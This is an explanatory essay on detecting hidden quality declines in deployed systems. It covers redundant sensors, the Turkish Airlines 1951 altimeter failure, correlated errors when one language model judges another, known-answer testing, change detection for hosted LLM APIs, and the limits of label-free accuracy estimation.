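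The alarm also stopped briefly while the car was still approaching the deer. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so their outputs matched and the check passed. The mismatch returned only when the radar detected the deer again. A car that relies on cameras alone, as Teslas have since the company removed radar, cannot make this comparison.

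### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul to Amsterdam crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), describes how the automatic throttle responded to one wrong sensor reading while a correct reading was available.

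The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The automatic throttle used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the left system detected its own error. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, but its system marked the reading as valid. The aircraft was at about 2,000 feet when the throttle entered its touchdown mode, which normally starts below 27 feet, and cut the engines to idle.

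The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working correctly. It kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose, and without thrust the speed fell. At 460 feet, about a minute and a half after the automatic throttle had cut engine power, a vibrating control column warned the pilots that the aircraft was close to stalling. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the automatic throttle was still on and pulled them back. By the time the pilots applied full thrust, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

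The crew had evidence that the two altimeters disagreed. The captain's display showed −8 feet and the first officer's showed the correct height. Several false warnings about the landing gear had sounded, and the third pilot remarked that there was a radio altimeter failure. But the manuals did not explain that the automatic throttle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was in use. The loss of thrust also looked normal at first, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual path and it needed to slow down and descend.

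The altimeter's failure was therefore only partly silent. The crew knew the height reading was wrong, but not that it was affecting the throttle. They also failed to monitor their speed, and they continued the approach when the rules required them to abandon it. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that it took all these circumstances together to cause the accident.

The longer history of the fault fits the definition of a hollow period better. Flight data from the same aircraft showed 148 wrong heights over ten months and 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few of them. Boeing had known since at least 2004 that a wrong height could trigger the throttle's landing mode, but decided that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Boeing estimated that in 2008, across this family of 737s, one altimeter gave a wrong height without a failure warning in 456 incidents. In another 2,075,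 the display showed an error or an altimeter did not work. On those figures, the system's own checks missed about 18% of its faults.

Comparing the two altimeters would have been simple. From 2006, new aircraft had software that prevented the landing mode if the two heights differed by more than 20 feet, but about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. The investigators' tests also showed that the software did not always work. Comparing two altimeters can't show which one is wrong, but in this case a third source could have, because one altimeter gave a height of 8 feet below the ground while the aircraft was holding an altitude of 2,000 feet.

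### Language models with the same wrong answers

A language model that answers questions about contracts has no independent sensor, such as a radar, to check it against. The obvious observer is another language model, and many developers already use one model to judge another's answers. This comparison reveals more when the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

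| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The figures for random choice assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Many questions have one wrong option that is more plausible than the rest, so even two unrelated models would agree more often than these figures suggest. The gap between observed and random agreement therefore doesn't measure how much the models have in common. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters to someone using one model to monitor another, because a shared wrong answer hides the error.

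Suppose a model starts making 100 extra errors a day on four-option questions, and a second model gets half of those questions wrong. At the Helm rate, the two models would give the same wrong answer to 30 of the questions, so comparing them would reveal the other 70 errors. That is enough to detect a decline that affects only the first model. If a new type of contract causes errors in both models and the second gets 90 of the 100 questions wrong, the comparison would reveal only 46 errors.

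Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. In the Hugging Face collection, the rate of shared wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. In the Helm collection, the difference for models from the same company was only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60% of their wrong answers, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate share about 74%.

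A buyer may also be unable to tell how closely two models are related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The researchers then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because shared wrong answers counted as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge was wrong. A model that has declined is more likely to be the weaker of the two, so the judge will probably overrate it when an accurate rating matters most.

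The models in the study are older than those in use today. Multiple-choice questions also make it easy for two wrong answers to match. Longer answers can be wrong in many more ways, though two models may still repeat the same false claim.

### What makes an observer independent

An observer is independent if its mistakes have different causes from those of the system it checks. In the pneumonia example, suppose a second classifier reads the same 10,000 X-rays a day, and each classifier makes 200 errors a day in November. If their errors are unrelated, on average both will misread the same 4 X-rays each day and they will disagree on 392. In December, the first classifier's errors rise to 500 a day. If the second has not changed, daily disagreements rise to 680, an increase almost as large as the 300 extra errors. But if new X-ray machines obscure the same signs of disease and cause the same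 300 extra errors in both classifiers, disagreements stay at 392.

An observer can be independent of the system for one cause of decline and useless for detecting another. Radar is a good check on a camera in fog. A second altimeter of the same type can expose a fault in one antenna, but both altimeters may fail together if corrosion affects them. A language model from another company can reveal a fault in the first company's servers, but may have learned the same false claim from the same websites.

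The observer also needs its own information. Three of the six pairs in the Apollo tests compare a sensor with the fusion module, which combines the results of all the sensors. If a lidar error carries through to the fusion module's result, the agreement between the two doesn't confirm that the lidar is right. A doctor who sees the classifier's answer before looking at the X-ray may likewise be influenced by it. The observer can also become less independent if its own performance gets worse over time.

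Different makers, designs or sensors are only indirect evidence of independence. A more direct test is to count how often the system and the observer are wrong about the same cases, especially under conditions likely to cause a decline. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against correct answers. A hospital would need to do the same with its two classifiers, using X-rays that already have labels.

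## Fourth view: test the system regularly with known answers

Supporters of the fourth view argue that a hospital should continually obtain labels for some X-rays and use them to test the classifier. The signals that the other three views rely on can all stay unchanged while quality falls. Counting the classifier's wrong answers on labelled X-rays measures quality directly.

Staff can check the classifier with a known-answer test, in which they give it an X-ray whose label they already have. Or they can pick recent X-rays at random and pay a radiologist to label them.

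### Proof tests and how long a fault stays hidden

A shut-off valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years. If it rusts in place, nobody notices until an emergency. The safety standard IEC 61508 therefore provides for proof tests, in which staff operate such a part at fixed intervals to see whether it still works.

Suppose the tests are T days apart and always reveal a fault. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, it stays hidden for T/2 days on average. If each test reveals the fault only with probability c, the fault survives an average of 1/c − 1 tests before one catches it:

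mean hidden time = T/2 + T · (1/c − 1) = T · (1/c − 1/2)

With a yearly test, a fault stays hidden for an average of six months if the test is perfect and 18 months if it catches the fault half the time. The formula assumes that each test has the same independent chance of catching the fault. If staff never close the valve completely during the test, repeating it will not reveal a fault that appears only in the last part of the valve's movement.

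The same arithmetic works for the pneumonia classifier. Suppose that once a week the hospitals give it 200 labelled X-rays and raise an alarm if it gets nine or more wrong. With an error rate p, the chance of an alarm is:

P(9 or more errors) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 8

At the normal error rate of 2%, the chance that a weekly test raises an alarm is 2.0%, or one false alarm about every 50 weeks. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 67.3%, so the mean hollow period is 7 · (1/0.673 − 1/2), or 6.9 days. In the December example, detection after 6.9 days would have reduced the extra errors from 9,000 to about 2,100. The 200 test cases would add 0.3% to the classifier's weekly work.

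| Error rate after the decline | Chance of an alarm at each test | Mean hollow period |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | 43 days |
| 4% | 41% | 14 days |
| 5% | 67% | 7 days |
| 10% | over 99% | 3.5 days |

Setting the alarm at eight errors would shorten the mean time to detect a rise in the error rate to 5% from 6.9 days to 5.4, but would cause a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. If the hospitals spread the 200 cases evenly over the week and count the errors at the end, the mean detection time rises to about 11 days, because the first count after the decline includes some cases from before it.

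### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used known-answer tests on people. Screeners search X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives and bombs, but real ones are so rare that a screener who has become worse at finding them might never find out. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener finds it and then gives feedback.

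Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the false threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

The tests may also prevent some misses, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In the first experiment on this by Wolfe and colleagues, as summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and US airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it,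 as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

People seem to miss rare targets for at least two reasons. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people need more evidence before they report one and look at fewer objects in each image. A screener can therefore become more likely to miss a target without any loss of eyesight or knowledge.

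Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback worked. This remedy also increased false alarms. Threat image projection also adds targets and feedback, but the evidence that such tests help is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

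If inserted threats do make screeners more alert, the hit rate measures their performance only while the tests continue. An airport that stopped the tests might cause a decline and lose its means of detecting it. The hit rate is also a much better measure of the screener than of the scanner. The weapon comes from a stored image, so it can still look clear when the scanner has started to produce poor images of real bags.

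### Unannounced changes in hosted language models

A company that uses a language model over the internet can't inspect it, and the provider may change the model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one the provider evaluated for safety. DeepSeek, for instance, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since introducing it in May 2024.

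The obvious test is to send the same questions every day and count the correct answers. This measures quality, but it needs many questions because a model's answers vary between attempts. Several recent methods cost much less to run because they only test whether the model has changed at all.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers collect several replies before and after a possible change, average the values for each token, and compute:

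S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

Suppose the means for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −2.4 to −0.7, −1.0 and −2.7. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is about 0.23. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and recompute S each time. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large, the p-value is 0.003.

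They compared this with two other tests on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some alterations were tiny, such as one extra training step on a single conversation. The table gives each test's AUROC, which here is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, and the cost of taking one sample an hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
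|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers then monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be stable. But they had no record of the true changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service displayed tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same.

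Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a test that needs only the ordinary answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences on the servers can change the choice. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and one token then appears every time.

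The researchers find these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They then collect 50 replies to each as a reference. For monitoring, they use five prompts with three replies each. If an unchanged model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, the three replies to one prompt will agree a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so agreement on all five is much stronger evidence of a change than agreement on one.

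In a trial on 53 services over 23 days, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public record directly confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per service per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different services and thresholds, so the difference doesn't show that changes became more common.

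A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), is designed to catch providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers' answers can also look unusual for the advertised model, because providers use different settings, such as temperature and hidden instructions. These settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. *API-TAIL* checks for those individual answers and was evaluated on 143,955 responses from real services.

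All three tests detect any change, including an improvement. The prompt "x" has no correct reply, so an alarm can't show whether the model's answers about contracts have become worse. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. This would save money, but a small sample can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error began, it affected 0.8% of requests. A monitor sending 15 test requests a day would then have reached a wrong server only about once every eight days, and one unusual reply would hardly have moved the average.

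### A few true labels and many provisional ones

Labels from experts are expensive, while a second model can label thousands of cases cheaply but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines the two. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of true labels to correct the error rate that the second model's provisional labels imply:

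estimated error = η · (provisional error on unlabelled cases) + (true error on labelled cases) − η · (provisional error on labelled cases)

Suppose a second model labels 1,500 X-rays and its labels differ from the classifier's answers on 7% of them. A radiologist labels another 100. The classifier is wrong on 4 of these, and the second model disagrees with it on 5, including those 4. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 7% + 4% − 5% = 6%.

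The second model's mistakes cancel out on average, because they affect the first and last terms equally. This works however bad the second model is, as long as both sets of X-rays are random samples of the same patients. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the radiologist's 100 labels alone. Without the second model, the radiologist would have to label about 270 X-rays to match that.

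The number η controls how much the estimate relies on provisional labels. When η is zero, the estimate doesn't use them. Zhang and colleagues adjust η from past data, increasing it when the provisional errors closely follow the true ones.

The monitor averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and raises an alarm when:

lower limit for the average error so far > upper limit for the original error + tolerance

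As with the error estimator in the second view, the limits allow for repeated checking. If the true average never exceeds the original error rate by more than the tolerance, the total chance of a false alarm stays below a level that the user chooses. Unlike the estimator's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on how the data change or how accurate the provisional labels are. In most of the experiments, the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for a hospital. Permitting a smaller chance would delay the alarm.

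Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier as photographs became noisier, and on a language model as questions became harder. At each step, they used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases.

| Task | Average error passes the tolerance | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with provisional labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
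| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

Provisional labels shortened the delay by about a fifth for the photographs and an eighth for the questions. A method that used no true labels during monitoring raised no alarm for the photographs. In a further comparison on the question task, the alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 made the provisional labels and at step 509 when the smallest model did. The gain was modest, and detection still relied mostly on the true labels.

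The running average also makes the method slow to detect a decline after a long good period. Suppose the pneumonia classifier has an error rate of 2% for 300 days, and then 5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average since the start takes another 150 days to pass 3%, even if the hospital knows every label. The hospital could restart the average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

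### Cost and late labels

Regular tests can take too much money or time to continue. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five hosted language models four times a day on a standard set of questions. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. If a radiologist needs three minutes to label an X-ray, labelling 200 new ones a week takes ten hours.

Supporters can reply that stored cases need labelling only once, and that provisional labels or a cheap change test can reduce the number of expensive labels needed. But a change test can't replace all regular testing, because a model that has not changed can still get worse at its job. If a company starts to receive a new kind of contract, the model may make more mistakes while its replies to "x" stay the same.

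Late labels are harder to deal with, since no expert can tell a lender in advance whether a customer will repay. Prediction-powered monitoring doesn't solve this, because it needs at least one true label at every step. The lender could run old applications, which already have labels, through the model every week. This would quickly reveal a software fault, but would not show that today's borrowers repay less often than similar borrowers did in the past.

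A hospital has more options, since it can get a label without waiting for the illness to develop. It also needs to update old labels, because if medical authorities change the definition of pneumonia, a classifier that still follows the old definition will keep passing a test that uses the old labels.

### Test cases unlike real ones

A test reveals a decline only if the test cases are hard for the same reasons as real cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with inserted threats. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners might therefore score well by recognising the artificial images and still miss real weapons.

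The researchers argue that threat image projection still serves its purpose because about two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they want the images to have fewer flaws. The much lower figure for bags suggests that an airport could improve its tests by inserting more of the threats into bags.

Stored X-rays have a similar weakness. They can reveal a fault in the classifier's software, but if the hospitals buy new X-ray machines, a test with images from the old ones will miss any errors that the new images cause. Continually adding recent, randomly chosen cases with fresh labels solves this, but brings back some of the cost. Tests also have to run continuously where the real work happens, and Anthropic's did not at the time of its routing error.

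Someone may also treat the tests differently from real work. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise their test requests and send consistent replies only to those. They think the risk to the provider's reputation would discourage this, because other requests could expose the inconsistency. A harmless rule can also block a test. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter, so single-token requests no longer worked there.

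Testers can make this harder by varying their questions and making them look like ordinary requests. But Abraham and Bucknall found that the legal terms of six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could deter outside tests, and they propose legal protection for tests in the public interest.

### Losses hidden in an average

Even a realistic test can miss a serious decline that affects only a small group of cases. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) studied malware detectors built into computer chips, which are classifiers that recognise malicious programs from counts of the processor's activity. The study simulated 453,174 single faults, such as a flipped bit in a stored number, and measured each damaged detector on the same 7,400 cases.

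A known-answer test would quickly reveal the worst faults. In one decision tree, a single fault cut the share of malware detected from 97% to 37%. But on average about 70% of the faults in tree-based detectors changed both the share of malware detected and the false positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers use this formula for the number of labelled cases needed to detect a change of ε in a rate p, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection:

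n ≈ 7.8 · p · (1 − p) / ε²

Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points in the pneumonia classifier's 2% error rate would take about 153,000 labelled X-rays, or all the X-rays from 15 days.

Many of these faults may be harmless, for example because they affect a part of the tree that few programs reach. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues warn that stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers or in the detection of one type of malware. They did not measure how often this happens, so the 70% figure does not estimate hidden damage.

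Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients are children, and the classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 22% for children but stays at 2% for adults. The overall rate rises only to 3%, so each weekly test of 200 X-rays has a 15% chance of raising an alarm, and the mean hollow period is 43 days.

A separate test using children's X-rays would detect the decline much faster. With 50 of these X-rays a week and an alarm at four errors, the chance of an alarm is 1.8% in a normal week and over 99% in a week after the decline. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends a similar approach for hosted language models, with separate tests for each area of risk. An exploratory trial on several model versions found evidence that targeted tests can reveal losses that overall scores miss.

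Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital ran such a test for ten groups, it would have a 16% chance of at least one false alarm each week. Raising the threshold to five errors would reduce this to about 3% and still detect the children's decline 99% of the time. However, the ten tests would need 500 labelled X-rays a week and would cover only the groups that the hospital had thought to test.

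## Can a decline be detected without true answers?

Labelling 500 X-rays a week, at three minutes each, would take a radiologist 25 hours. Supporters of the first two views want to spare the hospital most of that work by detecting a decline from unlabelled data. Supporters of the fourth view object that some declines leave no trace in unlabelled data, however much of it there is.

### Two worlds that look the same

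Suppose a company uses a language model to judge whether clauses in its contracts are enforceable, and the model classifies 950 of 1,000 clauses correctly. Then a new law makes one type of clause unenforceable, and 200 of those 950 are of that type. The model has no information about the law and gives the same answers as before, so only 750 of its answers are now correct.

| | Under the old law | Under the new law |
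|---|---|---|
| Clauses | the same 1,000 | the same 1,000 |
| Model's answers and confidence | the same | the same |
| Correct answers | 950 (95%) | 750 (75%) |

A monitor without labels sees only the first two rows. Whatever it calculates from them, it must get the same result under both laws. If it also uses random numbers, as D3M does when it draws alternative answers, the chance of an alarm is still the same:

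P(alarm under the new law) = P(alarm under the old law)

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate, so a monitor that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will detect this decline 5% of the time, even with a million more clauses. Accuracy estimates have the same problem. An estimate of 85% is 10 points off under either law, and any other estimate is further off under one of them.

Adding a second language model doesn't help if it also works from the clauses and has no information about the new law. The monitor needs information that differs between the two worlds. A lawyer who has read the law has that information, but the lawyer's answers are labels.

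With labels, the decline is easy to detect. Suppose the lawyer checks 30 randomly chosen clauses, and the company investigates if the model got five or more wrong. The chance of an investigation is 1.6% under the old law and 90% under the new one.

### The general result

Garg and colleagues, who developed the ATC method, proved a general version of this limit. Old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if they also determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input. This requires some assumption about what has changed.

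To put it precisely, let p_s(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and labels in the old data, and p_t(x) the distribution of inputs in the new data. The accuracy of a classifier f on the new data is:

accuracy = Σ p_t(x) · p_t(f(x) | x)

The last term, the probability that f's answer is correct for input x, depends on p_t(y | x), which is unknown. If f can be any classifier, p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) determine its accuracy if and only if they determine p_t(y | x).

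Anyone who knows the link can put it into the formula, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose two different links, p and p′, both fit the data. Take a classifier that gives each input the answer whose probability under p exceeds its probability under p′ by the most. This classifier is more accurate if p is true than if p′ is true, but the data are the same in both cases.

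Estimating one classifier's accuracy may not require the whole link between inputs and true answers, because the formula uses only the probability that the classifier's own answers are correct, averaged over all inputs. Confidence-based methods therefore assume only that the classifier's scores remain a good guide to its accuracy. This assumption is weaker, but it may still be false.

The result also means that no method works for every kind of change, because two assumptions can fit the same data and imply different accuracies. Suppose a classifier calls every hazy X-ray pneumonia and every clear one healthy. A hospital has 1,000 old X-rays with labels and 1,000 new ones without labels, and 500 of the new ones are hazy.

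| | Hazy, sick | Hazy, healthy | Clear, sick | Clear, healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old X-rays | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90% |
| New, if only the share of sick patients has changed | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| New, if a hazy X-ray means pneumonia as often as before | 250 | 250 | 6 | 494 | 74% |

The right estimate would be 90% in a pneumonia outbreak, but 74% might be closer if wildfire smoke had brought in people with all kinds of lung trouble. The hospital can't tell from the images alone which of these happened.

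### Three assumptions and how to check them

Most label-free methods rely on one of three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | How to check it in use |
|---|---|---|
| The link between input and correct answer stays the same | Reweight the old labelled cases to match the new inputs, then count their errors | Label recent cases that closely resemble old ones and compare the answers; follow changes in laws and definitions |
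| Only the class frequencies change | Calculate the new frequencies from the outputs, then the error rate | Label some recent cases of each class and compare error rates with the old ones; compare the frequencies with an outside count |
| Confidence stays calibrated | Estimate accuracy from confidence scores | Label a random sample at several levels of confidence; compare estimates from different scores |

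*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the reweighting method, called importance weighting. In the example above, hazy images rise from 180 to 500, so each old hazy image counts 2.8 times. Clear images fall from 820 to 500, so each old clear image counts 0.61 times. The 90 old errors on hazy images become 250 and the 10 on clear images become 6, for a total of 256 errors in 1,000 images, which gives the accuracy of 74%.

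Reweighting requires the old data to contain every kind of case that appears in the new data. If a new machine produces images unlike any old ones, there are no old images to reweight in their place. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of how far the link has changed is not well defined in such cases, and proposes a replacement. But the contract example shows that nobody can measure a change in the link from unlabelled data alone.

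If only class frequencies have changed, the hospitals can calculate the new share of sick patients from the share of positive results:

share sick = (share positive − false positive rate) / (hit rate − false positive rate)

In the pneumonia outbreak, positive results rose to 1,759 out of 10,000. If the hit rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 1%, then 21% of patients are sick and the error rate is 5%. The hospitals could have worked this out on the first day without any labels. But suppose a faulty machine had made healthy lungs look cloudy, while pneumonia stayed at 5%. The same 1,759 positive results would include 1,359 false ones, and adding the 100 missed cases would bring the error rate to 14.6%. Laboratory tests for pneumonia that don't depend on the classifier's results could show which explanation is right.

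Several changes can also happen at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of a change, and it addresses population changes and data faults that occur together. For example, a lender might attract poorer customers in the same month that a software fault starts recording some incomes incorrectly. Reweighting by recorded income would then treat some well-off borrowers as poor.

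### How close the estimates come

There seems to be no good count of how often each assumption holds in practice. The evidence comes mainly from studies that estimate accuracy without labels and then compare the estimate with held-out labels.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested label-free performance estimates in 6,572 settings. Their method, MOVAL, adjusts several kinds of confidence score separately for each class and averages the results. The table gives the mean gap between estimated and true accuracy for the classification tasks, in percentage points.

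| New data | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes, 95 artificial corruptions | 32.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, 95 artificial corruptions | 46.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions from seven other institutions | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

The last row is the most useful for a hospital, because those seven changes were real. With a mean gap of 3.9 points, a hospital could detect a drop from 95% to 75%, but not the 3-point decline in the pneumonia example. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, but a hospital would have to choose without knowing which combination suits its patients.

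The estimates were much worse for sensitivity, the share of real cases of a class that the classifier finds. MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points across the three tasks. One task had 100 classes, some rare in training, which makes sensitivity harder to estimate. For a hospital worried about missed pneumonias, sensitivity matters more than overall accuracy.

The gap was also large when class frequencies changed a lot. When the new photographs came only from the two rarest classes, it averaged 27.0 points. Adjusting confidence separately for each class reduced it to 21.7, which is still too large for the method to be of much use.

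MOVAL is meant for changes of scanner, procedure or site. Li and colleagues advise users to make sure that neither the labelling rules nor the patient population has changed.

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested directly whether calibration carries over to new data. He trained simple classifiers on top of eight models for microscope images of tissue, using labels from one source, and tested the classifiers on data from other sources. Across five hospitals that used the same definition of a tumour, training with more labels generally made the probabilities more reliable at the new hospital. When the definition of a positive case also changed, more labels could make them less reliable. Temperature scaling fitted to the original source also made the probabilities less reliable when a classifier worked badly on the new data.

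This fits the idea that label-free estimates are safer when the labelling rule stays the same, but the tests with a changed definition were extreme. In one, a classifier trained to distinguish two types of bowel polyp had to find tumours in lymph nodes, so the tissue and the source of the images also changed. For four of the models in that test, using all the training labels instead of 1% raised the calibration error from roughly 23 points to between 44 and 49. The effect was weak or absent in the other three tests of this kind. Across all the tests, more training labels made calibration worse in 86% to 88% of combinations when the classifier's AUROC on the new cases, a measure of how well it ranked them, was below about 0.85, compared with 1% to 8% above that level. But a hospital needs labels from the new data to calculate the AUROC. Koyun also warns that his calibration results depend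 on the settings of the simple classifiers.

Comparing models can be easier than measuring the accuracy of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models without labels after three changes of hospital. The best rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, which for six models means the order was right except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Such a ranking would help a hospital choose a model, but it would stay the same if all six became 10 points less accurate.

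Medical images may be a favourable case, because a tumour looks much the same from one year to the next. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that changes in the link between inputs and correct answers are common in tables of data, such as loan records, because important variables are missing. Suppose that among borrowers with a certain income, 5% of those with savings default and 25% of those without. If half have savings, 15% default overall. If a recession leaves only a fifth with savings, 21% default. A model given income but not savings gets the same input in both years, although the correct risk has changed. The paper compares methods on 7,650 pairs of old and new data, but this doesn't show how common such changes are among systems in use.

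### Hollow convergence

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) tried to detect another kind of poor quality from a language model's text. They use the term hollow convergence for a correct answer with incomplete or unverifiable reasoning. For example, a model asked for 15% of 240 might restate the question and then answer 36 without showing any calculation.

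Hollow convergence describes an individual answer that is correct, so a model can give many such answers without any loss of true quality. It differs from a hollow period, despite the similar name.

Researchers studied the effect of compressing models by storing their numbers with fewer bits. They collected 30,000 answers from five models, each at full precision and in two compressed forms. Compression lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points. A larger model, which had the answer key, judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was complete.

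Under the strongest compression, the share of hollow answers fell from 32.0% to 19.2% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 29.9% to 13.6% for one with 8 billion. The paper's conclusion calls this decrease an increase and attributes the effect to the small size of the two models. But two 7-billion-parameter models from other families showed no significant change, so the model family could explain the result equally well.

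The researchers then trained four classifiers to recognise hollow answers from the text alone. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hollow) and recall (the share of hollow answers that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best of the four classifiers, which used word frequencies, reached an F1 score of 0.53, and two scored below 0.30. About 23% of the answers in the study were hollow, so flagging every answer would score about 0.37. If the best classifier had equal precision and recall, then among 1,000 answers with 230 hollow ones, it would find 122 hollow answers, miss 108 and wrongly flag 108 others.

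This is much weaker evidence against label-free detection than the contract example. Four simple classifiers failed, but a better one might succeed. The category is also vague. Two people labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed on 21, each time over whether a correct answer was hollow.

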